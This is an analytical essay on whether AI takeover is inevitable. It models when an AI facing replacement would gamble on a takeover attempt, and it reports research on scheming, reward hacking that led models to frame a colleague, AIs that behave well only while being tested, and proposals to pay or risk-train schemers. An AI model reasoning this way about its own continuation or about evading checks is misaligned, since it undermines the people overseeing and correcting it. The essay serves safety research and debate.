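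Kokotajlo writes that he is not a historian and that the cases don't prove anything about AI. They do show that a small force can take over a much larger society, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens, which we would need to know to make a forecast.

### When an AI would gamble

An AI doesn't need to be sure of winning before it tries to take over. Let W be the value it places on a successful takeover, L the value of a failed one, and K the value of waiting or cooperating. If its chance of success is p, the expected value of an attempt is pW + (1 − p)L. Making the attempt is the better choice if this is more than K, which means

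p > (K − L) / (W − L)

Suppose W is 100 and L is 0, and the AI expects a 95% chance of success if it waits a year. There is a 10% risk that its company will replace or retrain it before then, which would leave it with nothing. The value of waiting is 0.9 × 0.95 × 100 = 85.5, so the AI should attempt a takeover now only if its current chance of success is above 85.5%.

Now suppose the AI learns of a new model that will almost certainly replace it, and the risk rises to 90%. The value of waiting drops to 9.5, so an attempt with a 10% chance of success is now worthwhile, even though the AI's abilities and goals haven't changed.

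Fear of replacement in this sense depends on whether replacement would stop the AI from getting what it wants, and doesn't require any emotion. If its successor would probably have the same goals, the AI loses little by leaving the work, or a takeover of the world, to the successor. It also matters how bad failure would be. In both examples, a failed attempt leaves the AI no worse off than replacement would. If failure were much worse than replacement, so that L was −100 instead of 0, the AI in the second example would need about a 55% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile.

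An AI's attempt at a takeover shows only that the AI thinks its chance of success is above the threshold, not that it will probably succeed. If its abilities grow gradually and it acts as soon as it crosses the threshold, its chance will be only slightly higher than the threshold, about 86% in the first example and 10% in the second. For success to be nearly certain, either the threshold has to be very high or a jump in the AI's abilities has to raise its chance far above the threshold before it acts.

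The AI could also be wrong about its chances. Suppose 100 AIs each have a 30% chance of taking over, and each will try only if it thinks its chance is at least 50%. Eighty of them judge their chances correctly and don't try. The other 20 think they have a 60% chance, so they do. Every attempt then comes from an AI that overestimated its chances, and only about six of the 20 succeed. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer such mistakes, but weaker AIs may face the choice first.

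Even if PauseAI is right that an attempt at takeover is only a matter of time, a successful one may not be. A single attempt with a 10% chance of success would probably fail. Repeated attempts would be more dangerous, unless the early ones led governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that their conclusion is about a superintelligence, which could wait until it was nearly certain to win. But if its makers or rival AIs could soon take away its chance, it might have to act sooner and accept worse odds.

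### Paying an AI not to try

If an AI gambles because it expects little from waiting, people could offer it something better. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying misaligned AIs to reveal that they are misaligned and to help against the more dangerous AIs that come later. It describes a hypothetical company in March 2028 that has automated all its software engineering. The company's safety team is preparing for the next, more capable model and doesn't know whether the current one is scheming (secretly working against its developers).

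Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote the proposal, says in *Linkpost* (2025) that an AI powerful enough to take over probably wouldn't accept such a deal. An early schemer without a reasonable chance of success might have no better option than the deal. In the second example above, the AI would prefer any reliable payment it valued at more than 10 to a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success.

The payment's reliability matters a lot. If the AI thought the company had only a 50% chance of keeping its promise, the payment would have to be worth twice as much. A payment promised for the distant future is also worth nothing if another AI takes over first, so an AI that thinks a takeover by somebody is likely may see little point in a deal, even with an honest company. The company also can't approach a schemer directly if it doesn't know that it has one. As Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds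 crazy. Is it?* points out, schemers are hard to spot because they try not to get caught, so the offer would have to be good enough for an AI to come forward by itself.

How much people would have to offer an AI not to attempt takeover depends on what it wants. If it wants as many resources as possible and values each extra unit as much as the last, then a fair chance of takeover would lead it to reject all but an enormous offer. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley and MacAskill (2026) use the example of an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over. People would have to offer it more than half the universe, which would waste most of the universe on paperclips and might leave the AI well placed to seize the rest. They add that the AI might not believe such a huge offer.

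One proposed solution is to train AIs to be risk-averse in resources, so that each additional amount is worth less to them than the one before. Such an AI would choose a certain $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If it valued resources in proportion to their square root, and a failed takeover would leave it with nothing, it would give up a 50% chance of the whole universe for any guaranteed share over a quarter. With the tenth root instead, about 0.1% would be enough.

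The same sums show that bargaining stops working once luck has little effect on whether the AI succeeds. If the AI has a 99% chance of success, the square-root version would still demand 98% of the universe, and the tenth-root version 90%. Forethought, the research group that published the proposal, accepts that risk aversion won't restrain AIs that are nearly certain to succeed, but expects it to work on earlier ones whose rebellions could easily fail.

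Some AIs might be easier to satisfy. A commenter on *Making deals with early schemers* argues that if an AI has only limited wants, people could satisfy it with a tiny fraction of all future resources, and that it would be a great waste not to make a credible offer. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly suggests that developers give an AI what it wants if this takes very few resources, so that it can concentrate on its work. It still treats preventing unintended motives as the first line of defence.

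A critic in the comments on *Risk-Averse AIs* thinks takeover attempts with very little chance of success might reduce the overall risk of takeover, since they would give people clearer evidence of misalignment than a deal would. Risk-averse AIs might instead do nothing, or take the payments, until other AIs took over. The reply on Forethought's newsletter to a similar worry was that an AI that accepted payment for compelling evidence of misalignment would also serve as a warning, without the damage of a takeover attempt.

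Risk-averse AIs would rebel less often, but the rebellions that did happen would be more likely to succeed. Suppose people offer an AI a secure quarter of the universe. If it is indifferent to risk, it will rebel once its chance of success passes 25%. If its utility is the square root of the share it controls, it will wait for 50%, and if its utility is the tenth root, it will wait for 87%. A risk-averse AI might also regard its dependence on human promises as a risk, and decide that taking control was safer once it was strong enough.

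All of this assumes that companies can give an AI the attitude to risk they want. They can only afford to train it on small gambles, but the caution has to hold when the AI has a chance of gaining almost everything. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, investigate this by training Qwen3-8B, a small language model, in several ways to choose cautiously when the stakes are low. They can describe astronomical stakes to it, but a model that small has no real chance of taking over. A more capable AI might be able to tell a hypothetical gamble from a real opportunity, and could behave differently in the real case.

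## Whether training would produce the same goals each time

An AI's goals and attitude to risk come from training, which involves chance, and are not written in by hand. If a company trained a superintelligence twice in the same way, the two versions might have different goals, and one might attempt a takeover that the other never would. Alternatively, the method might produce much the same goals every time, in which case chance in training would make no difference.

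### Where chance enters training

A neural network usually starts with random weights, and training adjusts them a little at a time. Researchers control the randomness with a seed, a number that starts the computer's random number generator. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), the seed can affect fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, mainly by changing the starting values of weights and the order in which the model sees its training examples.

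Reinforcement learning adds more chance because the model learns from its own attempts, which are partly random. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated several training methods with three random seeds each and suggests this randomness as a possible source of extra variation. A method that learns from ready-made pairs of better and worse answers was generally less sensitive to the seed.

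In reinforcement learning, as in Pólya's urn, early luck can compound, because a model that happens to try something rewarding becomes more likely to try it again. Suppose a model stumbles on a way to cheat about once in every 1,000 attempts. The chance that it has never cheated, and so has never been rewarded for cheating, is 37% after 1,000 attempts and below 1% after 5,000. Luck may therefore decide whether the model learns to cheat in a short training run, but in a long run it mostly affects how soon the model learns to.

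Luck can affect a model's goals only if training leaves more than one goal open. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that learned to play a video game in which it earned a reward only for collecting a coin, which was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway, an example of goal misgeneralization. Getting the coin and reaching the end would have earned the same reward in training, so the reward could not determine which goal the AI learned.

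### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hubinger and Hebbar, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process, and describes two extremes.

If path dependence is low, the training method and data determine the AI's goals, and chance details such as the random seed make little difference. Laboratories that use similar methods then succeed or fail together. A forecaster may still have no idea which will happen, but only because she lacks information, like someone guessing how a covered coin has already landed.

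If path dependence is high, small differences early in training can lead to lasting differences in the AI's goals. Two laboratories using almost the same training method might get a safe AI in one case and a dangerous one in the other. A company that wanted to copy a rival's safe method would have to copy it exactly, and if the result varied with the random seed, even an exact copy of the method might not produce a safe AI.

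High path dependence has an advantage for safety, however. If a model's goals form early and persist, developers can check them, and perhaps correct them, while the model is still too weak to be dangerous. If path dependence is low, later training may replace the goals they checked. Hubinger and Hebbar give the example of a general reasoning mechanism that forms late in training and erases much of what the model learned earlier.

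They were mostly agnostic about which picture was right. They noted that "path dependence" covers several properties that may not occur together, such as variation between seeds, sensitivity to small changes in the setup, and the survival of early features. A method might give the same result with every seed but a different one if somebody deliberately changed the data.

### A hundred copies of BERT

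In the classic experiment on variation between seeds, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same version of BERT and differed only in the starting weights of a small added component and in the order of the training examples.

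On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. McCoy and colleagues then gave them a harder test, designed to detect models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to treat a sentence as following from another if it uses the same words. A model that does this will label "the lawyer visited the doctor" as following from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On questions of this kind, the copies scored from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would have scored 50%.

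Both the shortcut and a real grasp of grammar worked well enough in training, and how far each copy relied on one or the other depended on chance. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later researchers found that copies that used grammar and those that used the shortcut lay in separate "basins". A basin is a region of possible weights where the model does well, separated from other basins by weights where it does worse, so ordinary training tends to stay in whichever basin it enters.

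This looks like high path dependence, but the copies were reasonably consistent on five of the harder test's six main categories of question. BERT is also tiny by current standards, and larger models may vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared how models with different seeds predicted the next word. The models' predictions became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. The larger models later slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty training runs, found that language modelling was largely stable across seeds.

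### Predictions converge, but goals need not

These results on larger models concern what they predict or how well they answer questions, and Yudkowsky and Soares argue that goals are different. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, they divide intelligence into predicting what will happen and steering towards some outcomes over others, and argue that "Accuracy converges; steering does not."

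Predictions converge because there is only one reality to check them against. AI companies train language models with a score equal to the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. Suppose an event has a probability p and a forecaster says x. Her average score is

p log x + (1 − p) log(1 − x)

This is highest when x = p, so she does best by giving the true probability. Anyone else with the same information does best by giving the same number, whatever kind of mind they have. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that predicts the view from a webcam pointed at the sky. Any competent system will expect blue, grey or black.

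Steering has no such common answer, since two generals on opposite sides of a war can be equally skilful and want opposite results. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, under which an efficient agent acts as if it had a set of beliefs and a utility function, which ranks outcomes and measures how strongly the agent prefers one to another. Evidence can correct the beliefs, but efficiency does not determine the utility function. More data and computing power will therefore tend to fix a mistaken prediction, but not a mistaken goal. The AI that ran past the coin could have become much faster at reaching the end of the level without ever learning to pursue the coin.

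This shows that competence alone doesn't determine an AI's goals, but it doesn't show that chance decides them during training. Two runs with the same data and rewards might well produce the same goals, good or bad, because the company training an AI gives it much more than competence. Experiments are needed to find out how much the goals vary.

### How misbehaviour varies from run to run

Nobody can yet read a model's goals directly, so researchers mostly measure how often it misbehaves. Much recent work studies emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. Learning to reward hack can have the same effect.

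*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, reports one of the clearest differences between seeds. The researchers trained models on coding tasks that the models could pass by cheating, then tested whether they would misbehave elsewhere. In one test, the model works as an assistant at a trading firm and can expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the rules. Olmo-7B, a small model, framed the colleague 65% of the time after training with one seed and 39% with another. When the training prompt also described the cheats, the rates were 44% and 71%.

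The seed mattered less on average. Across all the tests, the two versions of Olmo-7B misbehaved 12.8% and 10.0% of the time, and the two versions of the larger Olmo-32B 6.3% and 5.7%, so the choice of model made more difference than the seed. But with only two seeds per model, a third might have given a quite different result.

Jose and Stastny (2026) ran more repetitions in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that an honest solution would fail, and scored the resulting models for misalignment from 0 to 1. Five runs that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. In another four runs, the model first read about 56,000 artificial documents that presented this kind of cheating, known as reward hacking, as acceptable. The documents were meant to keep the cheating from leading to wider misbehaviour,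 but these runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55.

All four of these runs scored higher than all five of the others, which would happen by chance only about once in 126 times if the documents made no difference. The training recipe therefore mattered more than the random seed, but the seed still mattered, since scores within the group of four differed by 0.18. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no rise in misalignment, so luck could also matter by determining whether a model discovers cheating.

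*SimHack* (2026) draws on 325 reinforcement learning runs on coding problems and finds that when a model begins detectable cheating depends partly on chance events during training, as well as on the training recipe and the model's initial tendency to cheat. A simulator built from these runs predicted the range of starting times for a new recipe better than five real runs of that recipe did. Developers can still influence the timing, since training choices made with the simulator's help delayed the start of cheating by 96.6%.

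A safety measure that usually works can also fail in a particular run. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) compares several ways of preventing misalignment from spreading. Only one set of training documents worked with every seed. With each of the other sets, and with a widely used prompting method, misalignment spread with at least one seed. A company that trains one very expensive model therefore can't rely on a good average over many runs.

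Other experiments found little path dependence, or found that chance changed only the size of an effect. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule, which controls how fast a model learns at each stage, and found no meaningful difference in outcomes. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made models more harmful in every case. In the most extreme example, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was either 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed, and both scores are bad.

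The results depend more clearly on the data. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but that the length of the responses explained most of the effect. Researchers also disagree about whether models that become misaligned in different ways end up in the same state. Earlier researchers found that a very similar pattern of internal activity accompanied misalignment across different training sets. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) finds that the similarity mostly disappears when some of the training data is computer code. Suppressing the pattern found in a model trained on insecure code even made another version of the same model more misaligned.

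The laboratories' results differ too. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Anthropic got strong and consistent misalignment from reward hacking, while the UK institute got it only unreliably when it tried to reproduce the result. Anthropic, as well as Jose and Stastny, prevented wider misalignment by telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable, but Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from doing this. These groups used different models and training tasks, so the disagreement may not be due to luck. It suggests that one laboratory could succeed where another fails, even if both follow the same general approach.

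Most studies run training only once because it is expensive, so they can't measure how much of what they find is due to luck. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which covers 104 combinations, acknowledges that its error estimates leave out much of the variation between training runs.

### Goals in a maze

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closer to studying goals themselves, though with much simpler AIs. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes. Twelve agents learned to seek a single kind of object, such as a red cross, and 96 learned to seek one kind and then another. They then put each agent in new mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

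Training didn't require the agents to have consistent preferences between objects, but they mostly did. Brown and Young used the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, to rate each object based on the agent's choices between pairs. For about 90% of the pairs they left out of the calculation, the ratings correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

What an agent learned to value in the first stage usually persisted after the second, even when it no longer helped earn a reward. If the two objects shared a feature, changing the order of the stages could significantly change the agent's final preferences. The agents' values were therefore path dependent, but they were also fairly predictable. A simple model with 57 adjustable numbers, fitted only to agents with one stage of training, could predict the preferences of agents with two. A version that ignored the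 order of the stages did almost as well, so order had a real but fairly small effect.

The experiment trained each agent with only one random seed, so it can't measure how much an agent's goals would have varied by chance. It does show that an AI's goals can depend on its history without being mostly random, because developers choose most of that history.

### Whether different goals lead to the same behaviour

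Training runs that produce different goals might still produce similar behaviour. If instrumental convergence gives nearly every AI a reason to gain power, what the AI did with the world after taking it over would depend on luck, but whether it tried to take over would not.

A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose an AI's ranking of ten possible outcomes is random. If people switch it off, it gets one particular outcome, and if it stays on, it can choose any of the other nine. In 90% of possible rankings, its favourite is among those nine, so it has a reason to stay on. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results, in which most goals favour keeping options open.

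The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the idea in his 2024 paper *Instrumental Divergence* by asking what a perfectly rational AI would tend to choose if its desires were random. He finds some support for instrumental convergence, because such an AI would tend to preserve its present desires and prefer choices that give it more choices later. But he finds no general tendency towards the other behaviours usually associated with it, such as acquiring resources or self-improvement. He concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the view that superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe.

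Gallow also finds a tendency to leave less to chance, which could count against a takeover attempt. Suppose an AI gives every outcome a random value between 0 and 1, and can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D. The coin toss is the best choice in only 29% of cases, rather than one third, because the average of two random values is less likely to be very high than a single one. A takeover attempt that might fail is a gamble, while peaceful cooperation might be closer to a sure thing.

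The calculation with ten outcomes also depends heavily on what the AI is choosing between. Being switched off leaves an AI almost no options, so under most goals it would avoid shutdown. But an AI that cooperates with people might keep many options. If takeover offered nine outcomes and cooperation offered another nine, a random ranking would put a takeover outcome first only half the time. Nobody knows how to count the outcomes in a real choice, and dividing one outcome into several would change the result.

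David Thorstad makes a related criticism in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, also from 2024. An AI might have a reason to gain some power without having a reason to gain enough to permanently disempower humanity. Most companies want more money, for instance, but very few try to overthrow a government. Thorstad argues that the leading theorems do not establish that an AI would have a reason to seek that much power.

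Defenders of instrumental convergence can reply that nobody plans to build an AI with random desires. Companies want AIs that finish long and difficult projects, and more computers, money and influence help with nearly all of those. That is a good reply to Gallow, but it makes the argument depend on what training produces. Companies also train their AIs to follow instructions and accept correction, which would weigh against taking power if the training worked.

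### How many tickets would have to be harmless

Suppose that each training run is a ticket in a lottery. A fraction a of the tickets produce an AI that wants people to stay in control. Of the rest, a fraction c produce an AI that would take over if it could. The probability that a ticket is harmful is then

(1 − a) × c

If a is 10% and instrumental convergence is perfect, so that c is 100%, then 90% of tickets are harmful. If c is only 60%, then 54% are. So someone who thinks alignment will usually fail can still put the probability of takeover close to one half, because many misaligned AIs might have no good reason to attempt it. Even if every attempt succeeded, they could be 95% confident of takeover from a single superintelligence only if they thought at most one ticket in 20 was harmless.

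With several superintelligences, far more of the tickets have to be harmless. Suppose that a single harmful AI is enough to cause a takeover, and that the others can't stop it. If a fraction h of the tickets are harmless and the runs are independent, the probability that n runs are all harmless is h<sup>n</sup>. This gives the share of tickets that must be harmless to keep the risk of takeover below a given level:

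| Independent training runs | Risk below 50% | Risk below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 87% | 98% |
| 20 | 97% | 99.5% |

Copies of one trained model count as a single draw, even if a company runs a million of them. If path dependence is low, laboratories with similar methods also share a single draw, and the top row applies however many AIs they train. The top row also applies if the first superintelligence is harmless and prevents any dangerous ones from following.

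Variation in goals between training runs would be less worrying if developers could test for harmful goals. Suppose half of all runs produce a harmless AI, and a test passes every harmless AI but also one harmful AI in ten. If a company keeps training until an AI passes, there is a 91% chance that the AI is harmless. If only 1% of runs produce a harmless AI, the same test raises the chance to just 9%. And if path dependence is low and the training method always produces harmful goals, any AI that passes will be harmful, however many times the company tries again.

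The test might also get worse as AIs become more capable, because a superintelligence that recognized a test could behave well until it was over. Testing the model earlier in training, before it could deceive anyone, would avoid this only if its goals stayed the same as it grew more capable. The agents in Brown and Young's mazes kept much of what they had learned to value, but their training never brought them close to being able to recognize a test.

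## Whether competition makes single decisions irrelevant

Even if every training run produced an AI that did exactly what its owner asked, people might still lose control of the future. An organization that hands more of its work and decisions to AI may outdo a more cautious rival. If so, it makes little difference whether any one company or government holds back, because another will go ahead. This argument for a settled outcome depends on two claims: that competition will lead people to automate nearly everything, and that doing so would disempower them.

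### A group walking to a restaurant

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes a group of people walking to a restaurant. If somebody wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it hardly matters who does which part. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea, commented as tkgilbert that the structure of a market explains such a process better than the conduct of particular firms.

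Critch's main story is about a "production web". Companies buy software to advise managers, and it ends up doing most of the managers' work. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms trade with one another faster than people can follow, and within a few years machines do nearly all their work. Goods become so cheap that regulators, who look for harm to consumers, have no case against anyone. By the time people are sure the firms are acting against their interests, they depend on the firms too much to stop them. The firms eventually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

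Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, governments demand detailed reports from the firms, but countries with looser rules grow faster, and the stricter ones relax their rules or fall behind. The ending stays the same because slower firms and countries keep losing ground to faster ones. Critch keeps this competitive pressure in every version, so the variations show only what follows if it continues.

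He doesn't think the outcome is fixed, either. He thinks it may be easier to change the rules for all companies than to restrain one, just as it may be easier to persuade a whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one hungry member to drop out.

It is also unclear why automated firms would stop serving people. A company whose AI was loyal to its human shareholders could automate just as fully as its rivals. Suppose it earns 10% a year and pays out 2% for its owners to spend, while an equally large rival earns 10% and reinvests it all. The loyal company has 29% of their combined wealth after 50 years and 14% after 100. But after 50 years the company is 47 times its original size. Its owners have lost influence without becoming poorer, unless the rival is bidding against them for something scarce, such as land.

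### When economies and states stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, explains more fully how competition could turn against people. They think economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well today, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because none of these systems can run without people. For over a century, about 60% of US output has gone to labour. A government that treats its population badly enough risks losing its workers, taxpayers and soldiers.

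If AI becomes cheaper than human workers, households lose their wages, and firms have less reason to make what households want. People stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which speeds up the change. The government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies. It can also automate the police and the army, so it no longer needs officers who might refuse an order. Culture loses a safeguard too, because an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

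Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one of these systems to repair another can just move the problem. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people have money again, but they now depend on a government that doesn't depend on them. Even if every AI follows its instructions, people could end up rich but with little say or, worse, unable to afford food, land or energy.

The argument's weakest point is its assumption that states look after people mainly because they need them. The evidence for this is that governments living on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway, however, was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. Institutions may therefore last if people build them first, in which case the order of events matters. Norway isn't a full test, though, because it still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes,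 and no country has ever been able to do without its people.

Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. This is a weaker claim than saying it can't be stopped, and they suggest several places to begin, such as measuring how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

### Is the future of AI already written?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), the founders of the automation company Mechanize, make the boldest claim of inevitability. *The future of AI is already written* argues that physical limits and economic incentives have, to a first approximation, already fixed the course of civilization. It compares humanity to a stream that barriers can delay but can't keep from reaching the valley floor. In the founders' view, AI that replaces workers completely is certain to come, because a robot that cleans a room by itself saves the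 labor that even a better vacuum cleaner still requires.

The people who are surest that full automation is coming don't predict a takeover. They think it will be good for people and that companies will correct AI's faults along the way. Jan Kulveit, a leading advocate of the view that automation would disempower people, doesn't think it is unavoidable. In *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, he says that their determinism ignores the possibility that humanity will become better coordinated, and that a civilization able to act deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. Anyone who calls gradual disempowerment inevitable therefore has to defend both the claim that full automation is unavoidable and the claim that it would disempower people.

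Mechanize's best evidence is that different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert K. Merton thought that discoveries made only once were the exception. Barnett and colleagues add a recent invention that quickly followed its prerequisites. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

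These cases show that one inventor can often replace another, but not that every possible invention gets made. Suppose that many people work on each of many problems, and that an average of two per problem solve it independently within some period. If their successes are unrelated, the number of solvers follows a Poisson distribution. The chance that nobody solves a given problem is then e<sup>−2</sup>, or about 14%, while the chance of exactly one solver is 27% and of two or more is 59%. More than two-thirds of the inventions that appeared would have several inventors, much as Merton observed, yet about one in seven possible inventions would not have been made. With an average of five solvers, that share would fall below 1%.

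Whether a single decision matters therefore depends heavily on how many capable rivals there are. Hall and Héroult also lived in similar industrial economies and had read much the same chemistry, so their success is weak evidence of what would have happened in a different economy.

Barnett and colleagues cite the Aztecs and the Spanish, whose societies had developed separately for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and professional armies. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The Maya built one road more than sixty miles long but had no carts. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago points out that a wheelbarrow doesn't need an animal.

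A defender of Mechanize could say that wheeled transport did eventually reach Mexico. It arrived with the Spanish, who also brought steel and guns, and the Aztecs then lost their empire. If the two societies were on the same technological path, it mattered most to the Aztecs that they were further behind.

Clancy thinks that the major technologies tend to turn up eventually but that their timing and details are open. On this view, timing and details are open because inventors mostly combine existing things, and there are far too many combinations to try them all. A hundred components can make about 75 million sets of five. People explore these haphazardly, and whatever gets an early lead tends to keep it, as in Pólya's urn. Clancy's reasons for expecting the major technologies anyway are that the useful combinations may be few, that people can reach the same facts of nature by many routes,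 and that inventors can look ahead in a way that biological evolution can't. Clancy took up the question to find out how well policies that steer innovation could work, and concludes that they have enormous scope.

### Technologies that people held back

The United States nearly stopped building nuclear power stations, and no country has pursued human cloning. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to give up because coal and gas do the same job, and that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage. They think nuclear weapons are a fairer test, because nothing else is nearly as powerful, and many countries built them despite efforts to stop them. They also mention strong encryption, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s.

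Drago complains that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because whether a technology offered a decisive advantage is judged only by whether people developed it. The complaint is fair unless someone can judge the advantage beforehand. With AI that is partly possible, since a machine able to do any job would clearly be worth a great deal, so AI is more like nuclear weapons than cloning.

The record on nuclear weapons is mixed, however. Eighty years after the first bomb, only nine countries have them, and several others could have built them but chose not to. Restraint has kept the number surprisingly low, but not at zero. If one misaligned superintelligence is enough for a takeover, restraint works only if nobody builds one.

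People have also steered technology by paying for an alternative. Governments subsidized wind and solar power for years before either could compete with coal. Drago hopes that AI tools that make workers more productive could similarly hold off full automation. But he thinks the time to build them is now, while ordinary people still earn enough to be good customers, so his hope depends on what people do in the next few years. He also doubts that the present pace of AI was inevitable. OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and Google published the design behind modern language models, though it would probably have made more money by keeping it secret.

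### When competition overrides choice

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes society more than people's choices do. Scholars have mostly used the term as an insult. Allan Dafoe, who studied the subject as an academic and now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, defends a version of the view. He told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that a new technology only opens a door, and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Once one group uses the technology to gain an advantage, the others must adopt it or lose resources to that group.

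Farming may be an example, since it spread across most of the world even though it seems to have made the typical person less healthy. Dafoe thinks historians who study inventions up close are right about the details, such as people arguing over what a bicycle should look like. But the details matter less over centuries and across many societies, because groups that chose badly have lost out.

His account works only if the technology gives its users an advantage that hurts whoever goes without it. Somebody must also be willing to use it, with no authority able to stop them, and the competition must be long and fierce enough to punish those who abstain. The length and intensity of competition vary. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that countries adopt new technology faster when competition between states is stronger, because their leaders fear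 attack or coercion. If so, calmer relations between states should weaken the pressure to adopt.

A small game shows how much depends on what the competitors believe. Two countries each decide whether to build a superintelligence. These are the values that one of them places on each result, and the other sees things the same way:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
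| Build | 5 | 1 |

Each country does better by building whatever its rival does, so both build and get 1, although both would get 3 if they both held back. In this game, competitive pressure does override choice. But the payoff of 5 for building alone is right only if the country that does so wins something. Borretti argues in *On Inevitability* that if people in the West can understand why superintelligence would be a catastrophe, people in China can too. Suppose both countries think that building alone would probably end in losing control of the AI, so the 5 drops to 2. Each then prefers to hold back if the other does, and to build if the other builds.

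If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 3p and building is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when p is above 50%. It is now stable for both countries to hold back and also for both to build, and which one happens depends on how far they trust each other. A successful summit, or inspections that both sides trusted, could decide it. Two governments that fully accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would see nothing to gain from winning the race.

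### The officer who didn't pass on the warning

Competition can also make single decisions matter more. In another of Critch's stories, two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. One system malfunctions and gives a false warning. The war that follows kills everyone, whether machines retaliate automatically or human officers act on the warning.

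In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. His superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him, so nobody knows how much depended on him, but it did matter which officer was on duty. The nuclear arms race had produced a system in which one man's judgment might decide whether there was a nuclear war.

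*Human agency at stake* describes a reply to Mechanize that goes further, holding that a few people and events have far larger effects than all the rest, and that histories of technology therefore diverge. Petrov's case doesn't fully support that claim. Nuclear weapons existed before and after his decision, which may have changed whether anybody used them. Dafoe holds both views. He told 80,000 Hours that a great deal depends on the character and ideas of a few individuals at pivotal moments, and that this was one reason he left academia to advise DeepMind's leaders.

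### From "eventually" to "now"

Borretti argues that even if somebody is bound to build a superintelligence eventually, as many people think, that is no reason to build one today. Over a long enough future almost anything will happen, including human extinction, so calling something inevitable says very little. He compares the argument "this will happen eventually, so we might as well do it today" to reasoning that since he is going to die someday, he may as well die now.

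Borretti suggests attaching a number of years to the word "inevitable". Calling superintelligence "10-inevitable" means that nothing could stop it from arriving within ten years, a claim people can argue about. He thinks this claim is false because so few companies can spend the hundreds of billions of dollars the work takes. He also rejects the argument that superintelligence is too valuable to refuse. Rich countries have given up many valuable things out of caution, and he doesn't expect people to share in the wealth of an economy that machines run for themselves.

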